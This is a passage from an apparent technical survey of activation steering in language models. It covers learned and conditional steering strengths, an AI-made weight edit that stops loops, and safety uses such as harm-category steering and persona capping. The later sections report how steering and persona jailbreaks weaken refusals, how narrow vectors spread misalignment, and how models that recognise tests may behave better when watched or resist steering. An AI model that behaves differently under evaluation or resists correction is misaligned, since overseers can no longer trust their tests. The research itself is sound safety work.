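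Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They averaged activations over all the tokens of each prompt, since the condition concerns the whole request. For the refusal vector, they used only the opening words of replies, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me".

With the refusal vector alone, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, it answered, although it listed the European Union as one of the countries. A developer can also join conditions with "or", or reverse a condition to make a legal assistant refuse everything that is not about legal advice.

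### Strength that depends on the activation

A gate treats an activation just above the threshold like one far above it. A more general rule calculates the strength from the activation:

h′ = h + a(h)v

Zhu and Zhu point out that several seemingly different methods fit this form. In ordinary steering, a(h) is always α. With a gate, it is either α or 0. Directional ablation removes the component of the activation along a unit vector v, so a(h) = −(h·v).

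In the A-PSR method from earlier sections, Heyman and Vandeputte train a function λ to estimate, from each token's activation h, how strongly a prompt would have shifted that activation. The steering strength is αλ(h), so a developer can still adjust the overall effect with α.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use about the simplest formula that can vary with the activation:

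a(h) = c·h + b

Here c is a learned list of numbers called a sensing vector, and b is a constant. Let v = (1, 0), c = (0, 0.5) and b = 1. A token with activation (1, 2) gets a strength of 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and moves to (3, 2). A token with activation (1, −2) gets a strength of 0 and does not move. If c is all zeros, the strength is b for every token, as in ordinary steering.

The steering vector v comes from labelled prompts, usually 200 per task. Hsu and colleagues then freeze v and train c and b at every layer on ten prompts with the wanted answers, to make those answers more probable. On Llama 3.1 8B, this training took a little over three minutes, compared with 65 minutes to find the best fixed strength by trial and error.

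The tests covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and changes of tone, and used prompts that did not name the task. The table gives average accuracy when v is a difference of means. The gated version multiplies a fixed strength by a classifier's estimate of whether to steer.

| Model | Fixed strength | Gated strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
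| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% |

The gated version is no better than a fixed strength, so adapting to the context does not help by itself. The improvement seems to come from training the strength on the desired answers. The improvement also depends on the task. With vectors from another kind of classifier, accuracy on step-by-step reasoning rose from 42% to 76%, while accuracy on positive sentiment rose only from 86% to 87.5%, which is negligible with 50 test prompts per task. A learned strength can also steer two parts of one answer differently, making one field of a form positive and the next negative.

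Hsu and colleagues also replaced the steering vectors with random ones. On Qwen, a random direction scored 32% with a fixed strength and 72% with a learned one, beating the real direction's 65% with a fixed strength. On the three Llama models, learning the strength also at least roughly doubled the random directions' accuracy, but it stayed below the real direction's accuracy with a fixed strength. Training the strength can therefore make up for a meaningless direction by timing the pushes well. A random-direction control for such a method needs its own trained strength, or the comparison will make the real direction look more important than it is.

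*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) extends this approach to steer a model's language and behaviour together. It also keeps the intervention at every layer, on the grounds that later layers can partly undo a change made at a single earlier layer.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

Another language model built the best-known example of activation-dependent strength, though steering was apparently not its goal. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights without gradient descent. The small model often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of problems. After Astra changed 0.016%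 of the weights, the model hit the limit on only 33% of problems, and its accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It then took the difference between the two sets' mean residual-stream activations and rescaled it to length 1 to get a loop direction u.

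Astra then edited the feed-forward part of layers 15 and 19. That part of a layer computes 3,584 internal numbers m₁, m₂ and so on, and adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

The vectors w are columns of the weight matrix. Astra replaced a column w with

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

At α = 1, the column no longer adds anything along the loop direction. At a higher α, its contribution along that direction reverses. Suppose u = (1, 0), w = (2, 1) and α = 6. The new column is (2 − 12, 1) = (−10, 1). When the internal number m is 0.5, the old column adds (1, 0.5) and the new one adds (−5, 0.5), so the edit shifts the activation by −6 along u and changes nothing else. When m is 0.1, the shift is only −1.2.

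So the weight edit pushes along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the model's current activations. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe it as a special case of context-dependent steering. They kept Astra's direction, trained a sensing vector to set the strength, and improved on the original edit.

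Astra chose the columns and α by trial and error on training problems from MATH and from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems.

| Columns edited per layer | α | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

The model solved only 12.5% when the edit was along a random direction, which is good evidence that u matters here. Astra used the last version, which edits the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to the loop direction on looping text. Finding u took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours.

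Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. The program is set up to find the smallest set of column changes that moves looping tokens at least a certain distance away from u while barely moving productive tokens. This is close to a gate, except that the strength varies smoothly. Each solution takes about a minute to compute. Barry tested the results on new problems and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows checkable instructions.

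| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own reasoning | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The linear program does as well as Astra with an eighth as many changes. The last row uses a direction from Qwen's real loops. A simple repetition detector found those loops, so no language model had to write examples. This direction does slightly worse than the one from Astra's invented passages. Wang and colleagues also found that invented passages work better, by a margin they call substantial.

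Adding fixed vectors may be nearly enough in this case. Syed (2026, *A Bias in Disguise*) trained small sets of the model's weights by gradient descent and found that the changes were concentrated in weights that multiply nearly constant activations in the first three layers. Because those activations barely vary, changing the weights amounts to adding nearly the same vector every time. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

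Under Takehi and colleagues' settings, Syed's trained edits scored about 46% and Astra's edit scored 52.1%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edits did better, scoring 39.5% to Astra's 6.7%, because Astra's version still takes a long time to finish. Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength scored 62.2% at the full limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

A much easier way to stop the loops is to leave the model's long reasoning mode off, which is the default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a re-run with this setting, in which the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%. Most of Astra's improvement therefore came from recovering an ability that the looping had hidden. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Still, the combined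 edit scored 62.2%, which suggests that steering can add something beyond the change of setting.

### Choosing a vector at each uncertain step

The methods so far push activations along one direction per behaviour, but a research agent may need a different direction at each stage of its work. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) present SPS, a method that chooses among many directions, each of which has helped the model make progress from a similar point in other problems.

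1. Let the model reason through 200 maths problems. At the start of each new step, measure its uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, and keep the most uncertain 20% of these points.
2. At each one, let the model write 32 possible next steps. Another language model labels each as making progress or not.
3. For each step that makes progress, subtract the average activation of the steps that don't.
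4. Sort the starting points into regions with similar activations. Within each region, group the directions from the previous stage and average each group. The result is a bank of steering vectors for every region.
5. On a new problem, wait until the model is uncertain enough, find the nearest region and pick one of its vectors at random. Add the vector until the reasoning step ends, then check again.

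Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. If the threshold is 0.5, SPS intervenes only in the first case. The strength is the entropy's percentile among the 200 problems, so an entropy higher than 90% of the others gives a strength of 0.9. Because SPS intervenes only when the entropy is in the top fifth, the strength is always between 0.8 and 1, and the choice of region matters more than the choice of strength.

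The last stage picks at random because models trained heavily on reasoning tend to repeat the same approach on every attempt at a problem, so extra attempts add little. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured both the average accuracy of single attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. These are the averages over six maths tests, with the best of five other methods for comparison.

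| Model | Single attempt: unsteered | Best other method | SPS | Four attempts: unsteered | Best other method | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67.6% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

The improvement is larger over four attempts, which fits the aim of trying more varied approaches. Some of the six tests are small. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 70% to 83% means it solved four more problems.

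Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of SPS one at a time. Removing the match between the current state and a region lowered the four-attempt score the most, by up to 5% of its value. This is direct evidence that choosing a vector to suit the model's current state helps, at least in mathematics, where a judge can recognise progress and an answer is right or wrong.

### Learning from scientists' interventions

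Open-ended research often has no answer to check, so Karpf, Reth and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Steering*, take their steering directions from what scientists did while working with an AI research assistant. The team works at Autopoiesis Sciences, the company that runs the assistant. They steer Kimi 2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. Most earlier work on steering that adapts to context used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

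A scientist might tell the assistant to question an assumption, drop a line of enquiry or design a control experiment. A language model sorted these interventions into six categories. For each one, Karpf and colleagues generated a counterfactual, an intervention in the same scientific context that takes a different stance, such as accepting a result instead of scrutinising it. They discarded pairs whose content overlapped too little. The remaining pairs were 3.6 times as similar in wording as pairs matched at random from the same scientist's data.

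They ran Kimi with each version and subtracted one activation from the other at the last token of the response. In Ye and colleagues' tests on smaller models, the last token before the response gave much better vectors, which suggests the end of the response is a weak place to read activations.

All the differences shared a large component. Karpf and colleagues attribute it to the presence of an instruction to change course, and they project it out. It might also reflect who wrote the text, because scientists wrote one half of each pair and software generated the other. Projection is a sensible precaution either way, but it removes only what all pairs share. If generated interventions sound artificial in different ways for different stances, the vectors would still contain those stance-specific traits.

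Suppose two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average difference is (3, 0), so the shared direction is (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to (0, 0). The leftover differences always average to zero when the direction projected out is that of the original average. Yet Karpf and colleagues chose layers partly by comparing the average leftover difference at one layer with the average at another, which is impossible if both are zero. They must have calculated at least one of these averages differently from how they describe, so this part of the case for their layers is hard to judge.

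That comparison pointed to layers 36, 38 and 48 out of 61. A second comparison used only the model's attention weights and measured how much the directions one layer writes to overlap with those a later layer reads. It pointed to layers 36, 38 and 42. Metacognitive Steering therefore adds vectors at layers 36, 38, 42 and 48. The comparisons suggest reasonable layers to try, but only steered runs can show whether adding vectors there has the intended effect.

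### Three states and five modes

The system needs to recognise how the model is currently reasoning. To do this, Karpf and colleagues clustered the ordinary, unsubtracted activations at layer 36. They tried three to ten groups, and three gave the clearest separation, though two might have been clearer still. Separately, they clustered the differences at layer 48 and found six groups, of which they dropped one as too diffuse and kept five as steering modes. Scientists then named the groups by reading examples and watching the effects of steering.

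| State of the model | Number of modes | What the modes encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 2 | Searching widely and putting off commitment |
| Methodical | 1 | Setting up controls, measurements and tests that could refute an idea |
| Challenging | 2 | Enforcing constraints, finding errors and reversing course |

The average activation of the challenging state points 130° to 142° away from the averages of the other two states, which are about 85° apart. Karpf and colleagues conclude that challenging opposes the other states and acts as a brake. The large angles are not evidence of this, because the method subtracts the overall average from every activation. The three group averages, weighted by size, must then add up to zero, so the angles between them add up to 360° (the reported angles add up to about 357°). At least one angle therefore has to be 120° or more, whatever the states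 represent.

The strongest-looking result is that a context's state almost completely predicts which group of modes its difference belongs to. Karpf and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.993 for this match, where 0 means two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 means they match as closely as possible.

They calculated this on a retained subset with strong signals, which leaves out the diffuse mode and can inflate V. In an invented example with 300 contexts, 100 in each state, 80 from each state match their modes perfectly and the other 20 fall into a mode unrelated to the state. V is 1 for the 240 that match and 0.89 for all 300. Even on the full data, a high value would show only that the two sets of activations vary together. A shared cause, such as the research topic, could produce the same match.

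### The router

The router does automatically what PIVOT's users do by hand. When Kimi begins a response, the router reads the activation at layer 36 and identifies the state. A small predictor for that state then gives each compatible mode a probability p. The vector for layer ℓ is

v(ℓ) = p₁v₁(ℓ) + p₂v₂(ℓ)

and at each of the four layers, every generated token's activation becomes

h′ = h + αv(ℓ)

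The methodical state has only one mode, so its p is 1. The strength α depends on the chosen modes, and it drops when the activation is unlike anything in the training data. The router runs once per response, so the vectors stay the same until the agent begins its next response.

Suppose a layer's two vectors for the deliberative state are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the router gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The blend is (0.7, 0.3), so with α = 2 the steering adds (1.4, 0.6), which has a length of 1.52. Either vector alone would add a length of 2. Blending therefore weakens the steering when the vectors point in different directions, and the effect is larger when the router splits the probabilities more evenly.

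The router mostly reinforces the kind of reasoning it has just detected. If the model is deliberating, the router applies modes for exploring. That could help the agent finish deliberating, but it could also keep the agent deliberating, because the exploratory text that steering produces becomes part of the context for the next response, where the router may detect deliberation again.

### Two tasks and Columbus-1

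Karpf and colleagues compared steered and unsteered Kimi on two long tasks. In the first, the model investigated a research problem in AI using web search, code and notes. The unsteered run looked briefly at several ideas, then followed one for most of the remaining time. The steered run showed the kind of change the steering was meant to produce. It kept returning to competing ideas, tested one in depth, rejected it for a stated reason and finished with a proposal that included conditions for abandoning it.

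The other task was to design a rocket that lands on its motors, using only solid-fuel motors, which can't be throttled or switched off. The unsteered run soon settled on a design that descends on spinning blades, which doesn't seem to fit the brief. The steered run kept working on several parts of the problem at once and stayed almost entirely in the deliberative state. Karpf and colleagues consider this appropriate for a problem with no standard solution, but a router that reinforces the current state would also produce this result. Because the run rarely switched states, a single fixed vector for exploring might have worked as well.

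Two tasks are too few to separate the effect of steering from ordinary variation, since an agent's early choices can also make two unsteered runs diverge. Karpf and colleagues do not compare the steering vectors with random ones, with a prompt that asks for the same kind of reasoning, or with a version of the system without a router. They use random and shuffled data only to test the geometry of the activations. The paper therefore doesn't show which part of the system caused the differences, or whether an instruction such as "keep several ideas open until you have tested them" would have caused them too.

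The team also built Columbus-1, a research system around the steered model. It found eight previously unknown flaws in widely used Bluetooth software, and an outside security laboratory reproduced all eight. It also directed the design of a ten-foot version of the rocket, which the team had tested only in simulation when the paper appeared.

The security result is evidence that the whole system can do difficult work, but it is weak evidence about steering, because Columbus-1 includes much more than the steered model. A second model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data from scientists, adds strategic suggestions to the main model's context. These suggestions make the result especially hard to interpret, because they are a form of prompting with much the same purpose as the steering. Columbus-1 also has long-term memory, tools and access to human experts.

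### An experiment to isolate the router

A fair test would use the same model, tools and tasks throughout, without the second model's suggestions. These six conditions would separate the possible causes.

| Condition | What a comparison with the full system shows |
|---|---|
| Full system | – |
| No steering | Whether the system has any effect |
| The router's choice, written as an instruction | Whether a prompt does as well as the vectors |
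| One fixed vector, the average of all the router's pushes | Whether it helps to vary the push |
| The router's pushes in shuffled order | Whether it helps to match the push to the model's state |
| Random directions, chosen by the real router | Whether the directions matter |

The shuffled condition isolates the router's contribution. It uses the same vectors at the same strengths and equally often, but it might steer the agent toward scrutiny while the agent is exploring. If the full system does no better than the shuffled condition, reading the agent's state adds nothing. The strengths of the random directions should be tuned as much as those of the real ones, because random directions with learned strengths worked well in Hsu and colleagues' tests.

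The experiment also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on whether a run looks scientific. Karpf and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents, in which the agents revised their beliefs after a refutation only 26% of the time. A test could plant one result that refutes the agent's preferred idea and count how often the agent changes course. Some tasks should contain a misleading result that the agent ought to question, so that a model that abandons ideas easily doesn't score well. Scorers should not know which condition produced each run.

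The experiment would need about 180 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 40%. That is probably too many for projects as large as a rocket, so starting with short tasks that each contain one planted result would be more practical.

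## Worked example: safer behaviour and safety testing

Developers can use steering to make a deployed model safer, and testers can use it to see how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Recent methods have substantially reduced harmful answers in models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. But steering one safety property often weakens another, and the usual benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning mostly don't detect this. Steering is harder to judge as a testing tool, because steering that stops a model from recognising a test may also change its behaviour through other effects.

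### Several kinds of harm in one request

A request can involve more than one kind of harm, such as stealing private data to commit fraud, and steering against one can leave another in the answer. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAM-Steer to handle such requests. It has a separate safety direction for each of seven categories: hate, drugs, financial crime, privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

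1. For each category, compute a difference of means that points from unsafe examples to safe ones. This is the safety direction.
2. When a request arrives, take the activation at the last token of the prompt. Compute its cosine similarity to the unsafe average and subtract its similarity to the safe average. The result is the margin m.
3. Turn the margin into a risk score, w = (m − a) / (b − a), and cut it off at 0 and 1. Here a is a level that most safe examples stay below, and b is a higher level set from the unsafe examples.
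4. Add up the safety directions, each multiplied by its category's score.
5. Rotate the activation toward this combined direction, keeping its length the same.

Each category has a maximum angle, which Wang and colleagues tune in advance. The rotation angle is

θ = (largest w) × (average of the maximum angles, weighted by w)

Suppose a request scores 0.8 for self-harm, 0.4 for violence and 0 for everything else, and the maximum angles are 20° for self-harm and 35° for violence. The average of these angles, weighted by score, is 25°, so θ = 0.8 × 25° = 20°. If the activation is (10, 0, 0) and the two safety directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the rotated activation is about (9.4, 3.1, 1.5), which still has length 10. If a request scores 0 in every category, its activation stays the same. CAM-Steer rotates only the last token of the prompt, and the model then writes its answer normally.

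On Llama 3.1 8B, CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer from 72.4% without steering to 92.7%. Contrastive activation addition, the best of nine other steering methods, reached 87.1%. Wang and colleagues also replaced parts of CAM-Steer with simpler ones.

| Version | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
| Only the highest-scoring category's direction | 93.1% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
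| One detector and one direction for all harm | 88.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Addition instead of rotation | 87.4% | 83.6% | 95.9% |

Using only the top category's direction does almost as well as combining several, so most of the benefit seems to come from recognising the kind of harm. Combining directions should matter more when a request involves several harms. Wang and colleagues tested this with 628 requests that each fell into two to five categories. With CAM-Steer, 88.9% of Qwen's answers were safe, compared with 83.3% without steering and 87.3% with SafeSteer, an earlier method that they gave the correct category labels. CAM-Steer's lead over SafeSteer is ten requests, too few to show that it is better, although it had to identify the categories without those labels.

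CAM-Steer's clearest advantage over a fixed vector is that it interferes less with harmless requests. On the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe, CAM-Steer scored 96.0% with Llama, compared with 85.0% for contrastive activation addition. On six tests of ordinary abilities, CAM-Steer intervened on none of the inputs to Qwen, 4% of those to Llama and 16% of those to Gemma, and average performance held up. Wang and colleagues did not compare CAM-Steer with a safety instruction in the prompt, so their evidence has the same gap as the evidence on PIVOT's tutor controls.

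### Keeping a model in its usual persona

A model can also become unsafe when it departs from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the mean for answers that fully adopted a role, so it points from role-play toward the default assistant.

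Steering away from the assistant persona made the models more likely to adopt a different one. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it. With steering, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering toward the assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply. These produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the persona. Steering significantly reduced the jailbreaks' success rate, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusing.

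The axis can also show when a model leaves its usual persona without any jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved far from its usual persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

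Much of this movement, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift, seems to be a reaction to the latest message. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the change from the previous reply. A conversation that becomes more emotional would therefore move the model along the axis even if the effects of earlier messages did not accumulate.

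Distance from the assistant is also an imperfect measure of danger. When Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second, the correlation between the position of its first reply on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so keeping a model there is a reasonable precaution even though many other personas are harmless.

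To do this, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, a form of conditional steering that sets a minimum position on the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum allowed value along it. If τ = 5 and the activation reaches only 3 along the axis, the formula adds 2v to bring it up to 5. If the activation already reaches 7, nothing changes. τ is set near the average for the model's ordinary answers, so capping probably gives many of those answers a small push too.

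The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each model. They cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Capping also kept Llama from encouraging the distressed user. But 65% to 89% of these jailbreaks drew harmful answers before capping, so a 60% cut still leaves roughly 26% to 35% that do. The 60% is also the best result from many combinations of layer and cap, and Lu and colleagues then checked the chosen settings on individual conversations but not on a second set of jailbreaks.

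Capping might make a model worse at creative writing, since requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. None of the four ability tests measures creative writing, so a developer of a writing tool or a game would need to test it separately.

### What else moves

A safety vector can change safety properties other than the one it targets. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes for five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its 17 datasets cover seven areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour such as flattery, and moral and political judgement. A later version of the benchmark covers nine areas.

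They call the unintended changes entanglement and calculate it as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

over all the datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by 10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(200/4), or 7.1. A plain average of the changes would be zero. The formula treats improvements and losses alike, so a high value means that steering changed a lot, which is not necessarily harm.

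Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, whatever the target was. The largest average changes were above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a budget based only on reasoning tests would miss most of these changes.

The trade-off depends heavily on the target. For each combination of method and model, Siu and colleagues divided the intended effect by the entanglement. For reducing bias, this ratio exceeded 1 for 13 of the 15 combinations. For reducing hallucination, it was below 1 for 13 of the 15, and sometimes negative because steering made hallucination worse.

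Some side effects were hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination, in which an answer contradicts the text the model was given, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Conditional steering did not always help. One conditional method aimed at the same fault made Llama's answers more biased and less moral, and Llama answered harmful requests more often.

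### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce this over-refusal, but the danger is that the model will also answer requests it ought to refuse. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should leave alone:

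- general abilities, such as fluency, knowledge and maths
- closely related behaviour, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful
- the same related behaviour under attack, when someone adds a jailbreak to the harmful request

They tested five methods on four models. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they either included such refusals among the examples of wanted behaviour or used a method that separates proper refusals from improper ones. The table gives results before and after steering with difference of means.

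| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

In the first two columns of results, over-refusal falls in every model and most answers to harmful requests stay safe. The last column shows a serious loss that could not be predicted from the first two. Resistance to jailbreaks falls by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of method and model. Even with the method designed to separate the two kinds of refusal, it falls by 9 to 25 points.

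Steering can weaken resistance to jailbreaks even when its target has nothing to do with refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such findings. Li and colleagues (2026) found that vectors made by contrastive activation addition can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found the same for vectors that make a model follow a format such as JSON, and Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. The developer of a hinting tutor should therefore run jailbreak tests too, even though the tutor's vector has no obvious connection to safety.

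### From one narrow fault to many

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and their colleagues tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests and averaged the difference in their activations to get a vector. Adding this vector to the original model's activations produced coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, including disinformation and malware. Without the vector, the original model gave almost none. The steered model gave more harmful answers overall than the fine-tuned one, and fewer of them contained irrelevant code. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial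 advice and advice on extreme sports also made the model less safe.

This does not mean that a vector for hinting or for a cheerful tone is likely to cause broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on deliberately unsafe data had already misaligned the model that the vector came from, so the vector may simply carry that change over. The effect also depends on how researchers build the vector, since Korznikov and colleagues saw little spread from one area to another with theirs. Developers who build vectors from a fine-tuned model need to test safety well outside the subject of the fine-tuning.

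### Steering without telling the user

At least one company has planned to use steering as a safeguard in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally described safeguards to keep the models from helping others develop frontier AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, Anthropic said that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. When the safeguard is triggered, users now see that an older model, Opus 4.8, is answering instead.

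Unlike a visible refusal, hidden steering leaves a researcher who gets a poor answer unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the provider has steered it. The researcher may build on the answer in either case. The side effects described above make this worse, because the steering could also change parts of the answer that the provider didn't mean to affect.

### Steering a model that recognises a test

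A safety test is less informative if the model can recognise it, because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an essay on the limits of steering, describes how this problem has grown. In March 2024 Claude 3 Opus remarked that one evaluation looked unrealistic. By February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that Claude Opus 4.6 rarely deceived in its tests, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models.

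Testers can use steering to check how much this awareness matters. They build a direction from contexts that look like tests and contexts that look like real use, subtract it while the model takes a safety test, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic described such an experiment in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing directions linked to evaluation awareness made misaligned behaviour more common in some tests.

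Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of test conversations normally and in 6% when steering suppresses evaluation awareness. If steering with random vectors leaves the rate near 1%, the increase suggests that the original score depended on the model recognising the test. Otherwise, steering may have damaged the model's safety training, as Korznikov's results suggest it could.

A confound in the contrast could have the same effect. Safety tests often involve danger or temptation, while ordinary conversations seldom do, so a vector built from the two may encode danger as well as testing. Subtracting it could then make the model less alert to harm. Testers can reduce this problem by including realistic dangerous situations and harmless artificial tests in the training data.

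An unchanged score is also ambiguous. The model may behave well whether or not it recognises the test, or the vector may not have stopped it from recognising the test. Checking whether the model stops mentioning the test helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

### Whether larger models will resist

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this kind of testing may not last. A model can recover from weak steering, and strong steering makes its output incoherent, so the method works only at strengths in between. The essay predicts that this range will shrink and eventually disappear as models improve.

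Its evidence comes from a small experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models. A vector made by subtracting the activation at "hawk" from the activation at "owl" was meant to make the models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models did so at some strengths, but the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that worked was also narrower in larger models.

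This is weak evidence about steering in general. The vector came from a single pair of words, and the test for lost ability was just five programming questions. A well-known fact may also be unusually hard to override, because larger models probably store it in more places. The essay acknowledges this and adds that a model's uncertain impression that it is being tested could be easier to change.

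Other results don't show steering weakening in larger models. Learned steering did best on the largest model in both SteerScope and Hsu and colleagues' tests. In a reply to the essay, the developer of a method that steers through the structure of the model's weights reports no clear decline in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The essay's author answers that even if better methods keep appearing, safety testing would depend on finding a new one for each generation of models, which is a fair objection to relying on steering alone.

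A model can also correct itself while the steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes experiments that steered models off topic with features from sparse autoencoders. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself partway through and produced a better answer in 3.8% of cases, while smaller models did so in less than 1%.

The researchers linked 26 features to this recovery, and removing them made it 25% less common. Prompts about the model's own process made recovery four times as common, which would bring it to about 15% and still leave most pushes uncorrected. The difference between models fits the prediction that more capable models resist steering more, but the study had only one model of that size, so something else about Llama 3.3 could explain it.

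Resistance to steering could protect a model against someone who steers it for harmful purposes, but it could also counteract a steering vector meant to make the model safer. In tests of evaluation awareness, a model that notices the steering could cause problems even if it can't correct for it. Models can sometimes detect steering, and training can strengthen this ability. Ordinary users of a commercial model can't steer it, so a model that detects steering would have good reason to conclude that it is being tested.

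### Backdoors in 16 models

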